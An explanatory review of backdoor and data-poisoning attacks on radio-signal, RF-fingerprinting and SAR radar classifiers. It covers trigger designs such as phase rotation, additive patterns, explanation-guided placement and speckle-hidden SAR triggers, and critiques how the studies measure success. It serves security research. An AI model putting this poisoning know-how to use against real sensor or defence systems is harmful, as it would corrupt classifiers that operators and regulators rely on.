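# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on radar and radio-frequency signal classifiers

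## Learned sensor classifiers and how a backdoor gets into them

A backdoor attack on a machine-learning classifier corrupts its training so that it works normally unless its input contains a pattern called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the classifier returns the target label, which the attacker chose beforehand. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers in 2017 and on radio-signal classifiers by 2019. Later work covers radar images, radar echoes and other sensor measurements.

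Learned sensor classifiers sort signals by type. A spectrum regulator may want to know which kinds of transmitter are active in a band, and a radar operator may want to know whether an echo comes from a truck or a tank. *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2021) describes a civilian case where a mistake has direct consequences. In the US band from 3550 to 3700 MHz, commercial 5G networks must vacate a channel once a sensing system detects radar in it, and a neural network can do the detecting. Detecting a missile launch, chiefly from infrared data, is the same general kind of classification problem.

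### What the classifiers receive

A radio receiver picks up a rapidly oscillating voltage. It compares this voltage with a cosine wave and a sine wave at the carrier frequency and records two numbers at each instant, the in-phase value I and the quadrature value Q. Each pair is called an I/Q sample. The signal's amplitude is √(I² + Q²), and its phase is the angle of the point (I, Q).

O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, fed a neural network windows of 128 such pairs, each arranged as a grid of 2 rows and 128 columns. Each window lasted roughly 128 microseconds and contained 8 to 16 symbols, the units in which a digital signal carries its bits. The task was modulation classification, which means identifying how the signal encodes its data. Earlier systems relied on statistics designed by experts, whereas the network learned its features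 from the raw samples. At low signal-to-noise ratios, it had an advantage of 2.5 to 5 decibels over the expert-designed systems. Because nobody writes the rule that such a network uses, its behavior depends on the training data.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes taken along a flight path into an image. Each pixel gives the strength of the return from a small patch of ground. The image has the same format as a greyscale photograph, so networks built for photographs can process it with little change. However, a vehicle's appearance in a SAR image varies greatly with the viewing angle.

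Other radar classifiers use less than a full image. A range profile gives echo strength at each distance along the line of sight, so an aircraft appears as a row of peaks where its nose, engines and tail reflect. A micro-Doppler signature uses motion. Any reflector moving towards or away from a radar shifts the frequency of the echo, and moving parts such as rotor blades or swinging arms add their own small shifts, which form a pattern when plotted over time. An intensity curve is simpler and gives the brightness of a source at successive moments, such as an infrared flare as it brightens and fades. Track classification, which decides what kind of object a series of measurements belongs to, can use several of these at once.

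The network receives data from all of these sensors as arrays of numbers, and the training method is much the same for each. An attack that edits the arrays therefore transfers easily from one kind of sensor to another, but the physical methods of getting a pattern into a sensor do not.

### How a network learns from labelled examples

A neural network is a function that uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input into one probability per class. Training starts from labelled examples, each an input paired with its class, and a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label. *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) uses the common choice, cross-entropy. For a single example, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the labelled class,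 so the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. An algorithm then changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. Afterwards, the developer measures accuracy on examples held back from training.

If an input feature reliably occurs with a label in the training set, relying on that feature lowers the loss, whether or not it is a good reason for the label. A trigger is a feature that an attacker has placed in the training set so that the classifier learns to rely on it.

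### Backdoors, untargeted poisoning and evasion

Data poisoning means altering training data to change what a model learns. Backdoors are one use of it. Another is untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker tries to make the model perform badly in general, for example by assigning wrong labels at random. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and alters an input at the time of use to fool the model. Sagduyu and colleagues classify attacks by when they happen, and say a backdoor attack has to act during both training and use. They consider this its main disadvantage, because the attacker needs access to the training data and later to the model's input.

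Attackers usually accept that burden to conceal the attack. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random label flipping with a backdoor on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each attack altered 20% of the training examples. Label flipping cut the clean accuracy (the share of untriggered inputs classified correctly) of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from 90.05% to 83.00%. The backdoor added a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the corner of the image and changed the label to 0. Clean accuracy was then 89.80%, and the model classified 98.84% of triggered digits from other classes as 0.

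The contrast is not always so sharp. Label flipping at the same rate lowered the accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, by only 0.75 percentage points. So high accuracy on clean data is weak evidence that nobody tampered with the training data, whichever kind of poisoning is suspected.

### Origins in image classification

Two papers from 2017 introduced most of the vocabulary and are now mainly of historical interest. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered an attacker whom a user pays to train a network. The user checks the network on private test data before accepting it. On MNIST, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in one corner. The attackers copied some training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed their labels and put them in the training set. In the single-pixel attacks that made the network label one digit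 as another, error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger.

They then attacked a classifier of US traffic signs, using a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. The classifier labeled more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the classifier made the same error.

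Gu and colleagues explain the effect with an imaginary pair of networks, one that classifies the sign and another that overrides the first when it detects the trigger. An attacker who must keep to the user's chosen architecture cannot add a second network, but the weights of an ordinary network can encode both functions. In one of the traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that activated only when the trigger was present.

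*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who can add a few examples to the training set but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. Around 50 poisoned images in a set of some 600,000 face images, under 0.01%, were enough for success rates above 90%. One trigger was a pair of reading glasses that a person could wear in front of the camera. Two years later, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu applied the idea to radio, with an attacker who can edit training data but does not know the trained model.

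### The training objective

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, describe a poisoned training set as a mixture of clean and triggered examples. Averaging the loss over that mixture gives the standard objective for a label-changing attack, in which the attacker gives poisoned examples the target label although they belong to another class:

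L(θ) = (1 − ρ) · E ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + ρ · E ℓ(f(T(x); θ), t)

Here x is an input, such as a window of I/Q samples, and y is its correct label. The network is f, its weights are θ, and f(x; θ) is its output for x. The loss on one example, such as cross-entropy, is ℓ, and E is the average over examples. T(x) is x with the trigger added, and t is the target label. The poisoning rate ρ is the share of the final training set that carries the trigger. Training tries to minimize the total loss L(θ).

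The two terms correspond to the attacker's two aims of normal behaviour on clean inputs and the target label on triggered ones. If ρ = 0.05 in a training set of 10,000 signals, then 9,500 are clean and 500 carry the trigger and the label t. A network that does not respond to the trigger will do well on the clean signals and badly on the triggered ones, while one that always outputs t will do the reverse. To do well on both, the network has to respond to the trigger.

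When an attacker only edits data, the victim unknowingly minimises this objective by running ordinary training on a file that contains poisoned examples. An attacker who runs the training can also change the objective, for instance by giving the triggered term more weight than ρ. In clean-label attacks, where every poisoned example keeps its correct label, the triggered term takes a different form.

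A trigger can fail if T(x) looks like something in the clean data, because the network then sees similar inputs with conflicting labels. Fitting the poisoned examples then interferes with fitting the clean ones. Wang and colleagues find that success depends on the poisoning rate, the size and direction of the change the trigger makes, and the distribution of the clean data. Their main results cover two classes and a trigger that adds the same fixed change to every input, so they are a better guide to the mechanism than to rates for a real radar network. The results do suggest why radio differs somewhat from photographs. Noise and propagation already shift, scale and rotate a received signal, and a trigger has to stand out from that variation for the network to learn it.

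### What the attacker is assumed able to do

The attacker's assumed capabilities differ considerably between published attacks, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could do in that experiment.

An attacker may be able to alter training data, by adding examples or changing existing ones, or to alter labels. These abilities often go together, since an attacker who supplies whole examples also supplies their labels. But an attacker who can influence what a sensor records may have no control over how an analyst later labels the recording.

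Control of the training procedure gives an attacker much more power. Gu and colleagues allow their attacker to change the learning rate or even set the weights by hand. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists direct changes to a finished model as a separate category. Inspecting the training data does not help against these changes, because the data may be clean.

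The attacker's remaining power is to alter or transmit signals while the classifier is in use. In a dataset experiment, the researcher edits the stored array. Sagduyu and colleagues point out that an over-the-air attacker cannot do this, because the samples exist only inside the victim's receiver. The attacker can add transmissions to the other signals in the air, but the channel distorts them on the way to the receiver. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu assume that the attacker is also the transmitter, which makes the attack easier because the attacker can build the trigger into a signal before sending it. An attacker who wants someone else's transmission misclassified does not have this control over the waveform.

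### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. This rate can be misleading, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a researcher poisons the training data of a modulation classifier, with QPSK, a common digital modulation, as the target label. The researcher then adds the trigger to 200 test signals of other modulations. The poisoned model labels 190 of them QPSK, an attack success rate of 95%. A model of the same design trained on clean data labels 12 of the same triggered signals QPSK, or 6%. Poisoning accounts for the difference of 89 percentage points.

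Now suppose the unpoisoned model had labelled 180 of the 200 as QPSK. The poisoned model's rate would still be 95%, but poisoning would have added only 5 points. Because the trigger would already fool an unpoisoned model, the experiment would mostly have demonstrated an evasion attack. The 95% figure alone does not distinguish this case from one in which poisoning caused most of the errors, so the unpoisoned model's rate should be reported with it.

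The unpoisoned rate is seldom zero, partly because classifiers confuse some classes anyway. O'Shea and colleagues found that even at a signal-to-noise ratio of +18 decibels, their network labelled some 8PSK signals as QPSK, because the eight phase positions of 8PSK include those of QPSK and a short window may not show the difference. The trigger itself can also cause errors. Gu and colleagues tested a version of the traffic-sign attack that aimed at any wrong label, and found that the sticker lowered even an unpoisoned network's average accuracy by 8 points, from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored network's accuracy on triggered images was 1.3%, so the backdoor caused most of the loss.

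Studies also differ over which inputs they count. Abbasi and colleagues' formula averages over all test inputs, including those already in the target class, while Khan and Abusager exclude target-class inputs. With eleven equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model unaffected by the trigger would score 9% if target-class inputs are included and 0% if they are excluded.

### RadioML 2016.10a and MSTAR

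Many of the radio experiments use RadioML 2016.10a, a dataset that O'Shea and West (2016) generated entirely in software and described in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*. They modulated podcast speech for the analog signals and the works of Shakespeare for the digital ones, then passed the results through a simulated channel with clock drift, fading and noise. The dataset covers 11 modulations, 8 digital and 3 analog, at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 decibels in steps of 2. Each example has 128 I/Q samples and is scaled to the same total energy, so a classifier cannot tell a strong signal from a weak one by its absolute level.

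The dataset contains 1,000 examples of each modulation at each of the 20 noise levels, 220,000 in all. A poisoning rate therefore needs a stated denominator. An attacker who alters 1,000 examples has altered 0.45% of the dataset. If those examples all share one modulation, they make up 5% of that modulation's examples, and if they also share one noise level, they are all of its examples at that level.

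*Sequential Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Fast Automatic Modulation Classification* (2019) compares the RadioML dataset's role to that of MNIST in computer vision, a comparison that fits both its popularity and its limits. In *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*, Boegner, Gulati and colleagues judge that existing radio datasets of this kind have too little variety to show how a model would perform in the real world. DeepSig, the company that distributes the RadioML files, now offers them for historical and educational use and advises researchers to build new datasets from real data. The files are also limited for backdoor experiments because the stored signals have already been through the simulated channel. A trigger added to them therefore avoids the distortion that a transmitted trigger would undergo, unless the researcher simulates the channel again.

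MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) serves the same purpose for SAR. It contains measured images of military ground vehicles, and the usual task has ten vehicle types. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) lists it in its public catalogue, *Available Data*. The images date from the 1990s. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* attributes the continued use of such old data mostly to cost, since each new collection requires flying a radar on an aircraft.

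MSTAR's measurements are real, but its scenes are uniform, with each vehicle centred in the frame on open ground. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* reports that some recognition methods classified MSTAR images well even when the targets were hidden. Those methods must have been using something in the background that correlated with the vehicle type. High clean accuracy on MSTAR therefore does not show that a network recognises vehicles, and the same doubt applies to backdoor experiments on these images.

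## Radio-signal experiments that change training labels

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu carried out the first backdoor attack on a radio-frequency classifier. To poison a training example, they rotated all its I/Q samples by the same angle, changed its label and put it back in the training set. In their scenario, a receiver authenticates transmitters by their waveform and admits only one modulation. After training, an attacker using another modulation could get past the receiver by transmitting signals rotated by that angle.

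### Rotation as a trigger

A rotation by θ multiplies each I/Q pair by a matrix with two rows, separated here by a semicolon:

G(θ) = [cos θ, sin θ; −sin θ, cos θ]

The new values are I′ = I cos θ + Q sin θ and Q′ = −I sin θ + Q cos θ.

Take θ = 20°, for which cos θ is 0.9397 and sin θ is 0.3420, and a sample with I = 0.6 and Q = 0.8. Its amplitude is 1 and its phase is 53.1°. The rotation gives:

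I′ = 0.9397 × 0.6 + 0.3420 × 0.8 = 0.837

Q′ = −0.3420 × 0.6 + 0.9397 × 0.8 = 0.547

The amplitude is still 1, but the phase has dropped to 33.1°. Every sample keeps its amplitude, so the signal's energy and signal-to-noise ratio do not change. Scaling all examples to the same energy, as RadioML does, therefore leaves the trigger intact, and a check on received power would not reveal it.

In their main experiment, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used 8PSK and 16QAM, two of RadioML's eleven modulations. 8PSK places its symbols at eight phases on a circle, while 16QAM places them on a square grid of 16 points. They rotated randomly chosen 16QAM examples and relabelled them 8PSK, the target label. Their network had seven convolutional layers, more than O'Shea and colleagues had used, to make it harder for the attacker to defeat. They trained on 80% of the data, tested on the other 20%, and averaged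 the results over 50 repetitions.

With 100 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was above 90% at all noise levels. With 400, clean accuracy stayed very close to that of a network trained on clean data. The experiments covered a range of angles, and the paper reports that a small one is enough, but it does not specify which angle produced these success rates.

They describe the 100 examples as 10% of all samples and, elsewhere, 48 examples as 6%. These percentages have different denominators. The 10% fits the 1,000 examples that RadioML holds for one modulation at one noise level, and the 6% fits the 800 of those that go into training. If both modulations count, a training set at one noise level has 1,600 examples, and the 100 poisoned ones make up about 6% of it.

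### Two classes and no unpoisoned baseline

Having only two classes makes the attacker's task easier, because any misclassified 16QAM signal is labeled 8PSK and counts as a success. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu also do not report how many rotated 16QAM signals an unpoisoned network would label 8PSK, so it is unclear how much of the 90% comes from the poisoning.

The gap matters most when the signal is weak. At −20 decibels, the noise has 100 times the power of the signal. Suppose the noise hides the modulation completely, and 100 of the 800 16QAM training examples are labelled 8PSK. The training set then has 900 examples labelled 8PSK and 700 labelled 16QAM. A network that cannot distinguish the two modulations makes the fewest training errors by always answering 8PSK. Its attack success rate would be 100% and its clean accuracy 50%, the same accuracy an unpoisoned network would get by guessing.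 These results would look like a successful backdoor, although the network had learned nothing about the rotation.

This may not be what happened, but the possibility weakens the claim of success at all noise levels, mainly where noise is high. Where noise is low, high clean accuracy rules out a network that always gives the same answer.

A later experiment partly addresses the objection about two classes. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, repeated the rotation attack with eleven modulations and a version of O'Shea and colleagues' network. They simulated OFDM signals, which spread data over many narrow frequency channels, and defined the poisoning rate as the share of 10,000 OFDM symbols that the attacker altered. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels, the attack reached 95% success with 12% of the symbols poisoned.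 With 5% poisoned, success fell below 80% at the lowest signal-to-noise ratios.

Guessing among eleven equally common classes would give the target label 9% of the time, so the 95% at 8 decibels is unlikely to be chance. The 12% figure is less certain because Salmi and Bogucka ran the rotation attack as a comparison for their own power-amplifier trigger and may not have tuned it as carefully. They also use the same eleven modulations as O'Shea and colleagues, three of them analog, but don't explain how analog signals fit into OFDM, which carries digital symbols.

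### An unknown carrier phase

Ordinary reception also rotates signals, which is a more basic difficulty. A receiver measures phase against its own oscillator, and the result depends on when the oscillator started and how far the signal travelled. At 3.6 GHz the wavelength is about 8.3 cm, so moving an antenna 5 mm further away rotates every received sample by a little over 20°.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu model the received signal as

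y = Hx′ + n

where x′ is the transmitted signal, with or without the rotation, H is the effect of the channel and n is noise. They point out that the attacker does not need to know H. For this trigger that is correct. A linear channel delays, scales and rotates copies of the signal and adds them together, and the result is the same whether the extra rotation comes before or after. Editing stored RadioML arrays is therefore a fair substitute for transmitting a rotated signal, which is not true of most triggers. However, H contains a rotation of its own, and the receiver only gets the sum of the two.

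If the channel's phase rotation is equally likely to be any angle from 0° to 360°, it is still equally likely to be any angle after the trigger subtracts 20°. The 16QAM signals with and without the trigger then have the same statistics, so no classifier can separate them, however many examples it learns from.

Partial uncertainty about the carrier phase hides a phase-shift trigger in some signals. In a hypothetical example, the carrier phase varies uniformly between −30° and +30° in the training data, and the trigger subtracts 20°. Triggered signals then have phases between −50° and +10°, and two-thirds of them fall between −30° and +10°, where clean signals also occur. If clean 16QAM examples outnumber poisoned ones, the network makes the fewest training errors by labeling everything in that range 16QAM, so the trigger works on only about a third of the signals.

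The channel can also reproduce the trigger's effect. Suppose the training phases all lie within 5° of zero, so the network easily learns to recognise a 20° rotation. A user then installs it in a receiver with an uncorrected phase offset of −20°. Clean 16QAM signals then have the same rotation as triggered ones, and the network labels them 8PSK even though no attacker is transmitting. The user would probably notice that something was wrong, but might not realise that it was a backdoor.

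A test by Davaslioglu and Sagduyu suggests that the phases in RadioML were not evenly spread round the circle and that the network relied on them, which are the conditions in which a rotation trigger can work. As a defence, they rotated the training signals by random angles, and clean accuracy at 10 decibels fell from 80% to 52%. It fell to 37% when they also rotated the test signals. If the phases had already been evenly spread, the extra rotations would have changed nothing. (Guessing between two equally common classes would give 50%, so this test probably used more than two of the eleven classes.)

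Salmi and Bogucka's channel model includes a separate phase offset for each received symbol, but they don't give the range of these offsets. If the offsets had covered the full circle, the rotation attack should have failed, so its 95% success suggests a narrower range. Neither study shows that the attack would work on a receiver with an arbitrary carrier phase.

Two other details limit how far the rotation result generalises. A 90° rotation would be undetectable in 16QAM because the grid looks the same afterwards. The phase of a frequency-modulated speech signal already varies through the full circle, so adding a fixed rotation would leave little for a network to recognise.

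### Triggers added to the signal

Most later attacks add values to the samples instead of rotating them. According to Salmi and Bogucka, *Random Location Poisoning Backdoor Attack Against Automatic Modulation Classification in Wireless Networks* (Li and colleagues, 2023) used low-power Gaussian noise to change the amplitude of I/Q samples at random positions. The trigger is inconspicuous because it resembles the noise that any receiver picks up, but the network has to distinguish it from that noise, which becomes harder as the signal gets weaker.

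A fixed pattern is easier to learn. Vavilapalli, Baishya and colleagues (2024), in *Input Agnostic Trojan Attack for Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classification*, made one from two random vectors, one for the I values and one for the Q values. They used Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, a standard procedure that makes vectors perpendicular. It keeps the first vector a and replaces the second, b, with

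b′ = b − ((a · b) / (a · a)) a

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 3), then a · b and a · a are both 5, so b′ = (1, 3) − (2, 1) = (−1, 2). The product a · b′ is −2 + 2 = 0, which confirms that the two are perpendicular. A real trigger applies the same arithmetic to vectors as long as the signal window.

A network can detect a weak fixed pattern by combining evidence from the whole window. Comparing 128 samples with a known pattern can raise the pattern's power relative to the noise by a factor of up to 128, or 21 decibels. Even so, this trigger did worse than rotation in Salmi and Bogucka's comparison. It needed 15% poisoning to reach 95% success at 8 decibels, and with 5% poisoning its success fell below 70% at low signal-to-noise ratios. These figures are open to the same doubt as those for rotation, because they come from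 researchers testing a competing method.

An inspector can search for a trigger that never changes, so *AT-GAN* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) generates a different one for each signal. It trains three networks together: a generator that produces the trigger, a discriminator that keeps the change small, and the modulation classifier, which learns from the poisoned signals. Xu and colleagues report better attack performance than earlier methods on two benchmark datasets.

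The adaptive trigger requires more of the attacker than the rotation attack, which requires only knowing the angle. An AT-GAN attacker must run the generator on each signal before sending it, and so must know the waveform in advance. Training the generator against the classifier also requires either control of the classifier's training or a good substitute for the victim's network. *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification via Stealthy Trigger* explicitly makes the stronger assumption that the attacker controls training, because the developer outsources it to an outside provider.

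### Identifying transmitters by their hardware

Small manufacturing imperfections in a transmitter's analog parts distort its signal, so even two transmitters of the same model differ slightly. RF fingerprinting uses these distortions to identify individual devices, often for authentication. Zhao, Wang and colleagues attacked RF fingerprinting classifiers in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting* (INFOCOM 2024). Their attacker alters 10% of the training set but has no access to the victim's network or training procedure.

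The attacker first trains a small substitute network on the data to be poisoned, then uses LIME to estimate which parts of an input influence the network's output. Each input has 256 I/Q samples, divided into eight blocks of 32. LIME sets random blocks to zero, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model whose weights measure each block's influence. The attacker averages these weights over the target device's signals and puts the trigger in the block with the highest average.

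The trigger's values come from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The attacker uses the average compressed form of the target device's signals, so a triggered signal contains some of the target's features in the block that matters most for recognising it. The method assumes that hardware imperfections show up in similar places whichever network classifies the signals, so that the block that matters most to the substitute network also matters to the real one.

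Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on three sets of Wi-Fi recordings, on the three combined, and on recordings of LoRa, a low-power protocol for small connected devices. The sets covered between 10 and 130 devices. The attack's success rate exceeded 97% in most cases. The researchers compared their trigger with a crude one that alters the first eight samples, with Gaussian noise, and with Gaussian noise confined to the block that LIME selects. The results below are for ORACLE, a dataset of 16 software radios of the same model. CNN is a convolutional network, and GRU is a recurrent network that processes the samples in order.

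| Trigger | CNN clean accuracy | CNN attack success | GRU clean accuracy | GRU attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 93.9% | – | 84.3% | – |
| First eight samples altered | 84.3% | 97.1% | 78.6% | 96.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.9% | 92.1% | 79.2% | 15.7% |
| Gaussian noise in LIME's block | 87.3% | 97.5% | 80.2% | 97.8% |
| Autoencoder values in LIME's block | 87.6% | 97.9% | 80.9% | 97.1% |

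The crude trigger was nearly as successful as the elaborate one. The added complexity mainly made the trigger smaller and reduced the loss of accuracy on clean signals.

LIME's contribution is less clear. Confining the noise to one block chosen with LIME raised success against the GRU from 15.7% to 97.8%, but altering the first eight samples, with no such choice, achieved 96.9%. Concentrating the change in a short stretch may therefore matter more than which stretch it is. Zhao and colleagues did not test the same noise in a randomly chosen block, which would have separated the effect of concentration from that of position.

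All four attacks also reduced clean accuracy on ORACLE, by 6 to 10 percentage points for the CNN. The usual claim that a backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs is therefore only roughly true here. This may be because the 16 radios are the same model and hard to tell apart, and learning the trigger interferes with learning the small differences between them. On CORES, a set of recordings from 58 consumer Wi-Fi cards, the CNN's clean accuracy was 99.5% without poisoning and 99.7% with it, and the attack succeeded every time.

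Before classification, many systems convert I/Q samples into a spectrogram, which shows how a signal's strength is distributed over frequency and time. The autoencoder trigger still worked fairly well after this conversion. On ORACLE, its success rate was 93.8% against a CNN that used spectrograms, compared with 97.9% against the one that used raw samples. On WiSig, a Wi-Fi dataset with 130 devices, the rate rose from 97.8% with raw samples to 99.2% with spectrograms. Zhao and colleagues suggest that triggers lose some of their effect in the conversion, which fits the ORACLE result but not the WiSig one.

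*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks Against Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a journal version of this work. Salmi and Bogucka (2026) apply explanation-guided placement to modulation classification in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*. They build the trigger from a typical example of a class and principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and add it before transmission. They report high success against several classifiers over a wide range of noise levels while poisoning a small share of the training data.

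Another successor removes the need to alter the victim's labelled data. Developers often start with a pre-trained model that turns a signal into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then train a small classifier on those numbers. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes an attacker who retrains the pre-trained model so that each of several triggers produces a representation chosen in advance. This takes a small amount of unlabelled data, which can differ from the data the developer will use. Tests on Wi-Fi and LoRa covered both raw samples and time-frequency inputs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues followed with a journal article, *Unveiling the Threat* (2026). The attacker cannot simply choose a target label, because the developer's classifier assigns each planted representation to a device. Using several triggers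 presumably improves the odds that at least one will be classified as a device useful to the attacker.

### Simulated and recorded signals

In a simulation, a researcher can set the noise, the channel and the carrier phase, and knows the correct label for every signal. They could easily settle the doubts about rotation by widening the range of carrier phases step by step, measuring attack success at each width, and giving the same rotated signals to an unpoisoned network. Neither Davaslioglu and Sagduyu nor Salmi and Bogucka report such a test.

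The answer would still depend on the simulation's settings. If the oscillators of a transmitter and a receiver differ by one part in a million at 3.6 GHz, their phases drift apart by 3,600 turns a second. Over a RadioML window of 128 microseconds, that is nearly half a turn, much more than a 20° trigger. A simulation with a tenth of this drift could give a quite different success rate, and researchers can find out which setting is realistic only by measuring real equipment.

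Zhao and colleagues wrote the trigger into stored recordings, so it never passed through the real transmitters, channels and receivers that shaped the clean signals. Triggers in edited RadioML files also skip the channel, but here the trigger skips the attacker's hardware too, which has its own fingerprint. High success on edited recordings therefore does not show that a change to 32 samples would survive transmission. WiSig would allow a partial check, because it contains the same kind of transmissions recorded with 41 receivers. A researcher could poison recordings from some receivers and test the trigger on recordings from others.

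Neither kind of dataset can show whether an attacker could get the access the experiment assumes. ORACLE has 128,000 recordings, so poisoning 10% of a training set drawn from it means altering roughly ten thousand of them. Chen and colleagues' attack on face recognition worked at a poisoning rate more than a thousand times lower. Zhao and colleagues tested only a 10% rate, so their results don't establish whether attacks on radio fingerprinting need that much poisoned data.

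## Experiments on radar images and radar echoes

Backdoor attacks on radar images appeared several years after those on radio signals. In *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reviewed attacks on classifiers of radar images and range profiles, and knew of no public backdoor research on either type of data. Every attack on radar data in their review is an evasion attack.

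By then, researchers had put backdoors into classifiers of other satellite images. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes a label-changing attack and a less visible method by Dräger and colleagues. The second method uses a wavelet transform to separate coarse structure from fine detail in both the clean image and a trigger image, then blends the two. This filters out the trigger image's fine detail, so the change is hard to see. An attacker can edit a stored SAR image in the same way, but SAR images contain a kind of noise that photographs lack.

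### Speckle

A SAR pixel covers a patch of ground with many small reflectors, such as stones and stems. Their echoes reach the radar with different phases, so they reinforce one another in some patches and partly cancel in others. This makes even a uniform field look grainy. The grain, called speckle, is multiplicative, meaning that it scales the underlying brightness, so bright areas fluctuate more than dark ones.

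Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, model a pixel's intensity x with a Gamma distribution:

p(x; μ, L) = L^L x^(L−1) e^(−Lx/μ) / (μ^L Γ(L)), for x > 0

Here μ is the mean intensity and Γ is the Gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. L is the number of looks, roughly the number of independent measurements that the radar processor averages for each pixel. The standard deviation is μ/√L, so averaging more looks reduces speckle.

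Suppose the mean pixel brightness is 100. With one look, the standard deviation is also 100, and a pixel exceeds 200 with probability e^(−2), or 13.5%. With four looks, the standard deviation falls to 50 and the probability to 4.2%. In a one-look image of 128 × 128 pixels, about 2,200 would be more than twice as bright as the mean, so an inspector would have no reason to notice one more pixel whose brightness an attacker had doubled.

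A larger trigger is easier to see. If the speckle in neighbouring pixels is independent, the average of a 3 × 3 block has a standard deviation of 33 and exceeds 200 only 0.7% of the time. About a dozen blocks per image would still exceed 200 by chance, so an inspector who does not know where to look could not pick out the trigger.

During training, the network has an advantage over this inspector because it uses many poisoned images with the trigger in the same place. Averaging 100 of them reduces the block's standard deviation to 3.3, while doubling the brightness still adds 100. The network can therefore learn a pattern that is inconspicuous in any one image. Once in use, however, the classifier has to recognise the trigger in a single image, and speckle makes that harder too.

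Speckle also hides a trigger of a given intensity better in bright areas than in dark ones. In a single-look image, an added intensity of 50 is half a standard deviation where the mean is 100, but five standard deviations in a radar shadow where the mean is 10.

### Searching for an inconspicuous trigger

Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, used a genetic algorithm to find triggers that are effective and hard to see. The algorithm starts with random combinations of pixels altered by Gaussian noise. It repeatedly combines and mutates the better candidates, judging each by its attack success rate and by the L2 distance between the clean and triggered images (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The search also limits how much the backdoored network's classification error can differ from a clean network's.

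The algorithm, a version of NSGA-II, favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both success and distance, rather than combining the two into a single score. Suppose trigger A has 95% success at a distance of 0.3, B has 90% at 0.2, and C has 88% at 0.25. C drops out because B is better on both measures. A and B remain because A is more successful and B is less visible.

The tests covered six kinds of neural network and two datasets, MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship, which contains ship images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3. Zeng and colleagues report that their attack outperformed five existing attacks on both success and distance. Their abstract gives no success rates, distances or poisoning rates, so it does not show how large the improvement was.

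L2 distance is also a questionable measure of how visible a trigger is in a SAR image. Changing nine pixels by 0.1 each gives a distance of 0.3, and so does changing 900 pixels by 0.01 each. It also treats a change in a dark shadow the same as an equal change on a bright vehicle, although speckle would hide only the change on the vehicle. A trigger with a smaller L2 distance could therefore be easier to spot than one with a larger distance.

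The search probably also requires a lot of computing. To measure a candidate trigger's success rate, the attacker needs a network trained on data containing that trigger. A hypothetical search with 50 candidates in each of 40 generations would need up to 2,000 trained networks unless the attacker found a shortcut. An attacker who can only edit data would have to run the search on a substitute network and hope that the trigger also works on the victim's.

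### The claim to be first

The abstract of *CMo-IABA* also states that no research existed on backdoor attacks against SAR image classifiers. That agrees with the 2023 review by Gao and colleagues, but it was out of date by 2026. Two years earlier, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *DACO-BD*, had tested a defence for SAR classifiers against five types of backdoor attack, using MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship. All four authors of the 2026 paper also worked on this one. (The 2024 abstract lists a third SAR dataset, UC Merced Land-Use, which actually consists of aerial photographs.)

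In 2025, another group published *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in SAR Target Recognition with ASCM-Based Physically Realizable Triggers*, an attack designed to use triggers that a real reflector could produce. *CMo-IABA* cites neither work.

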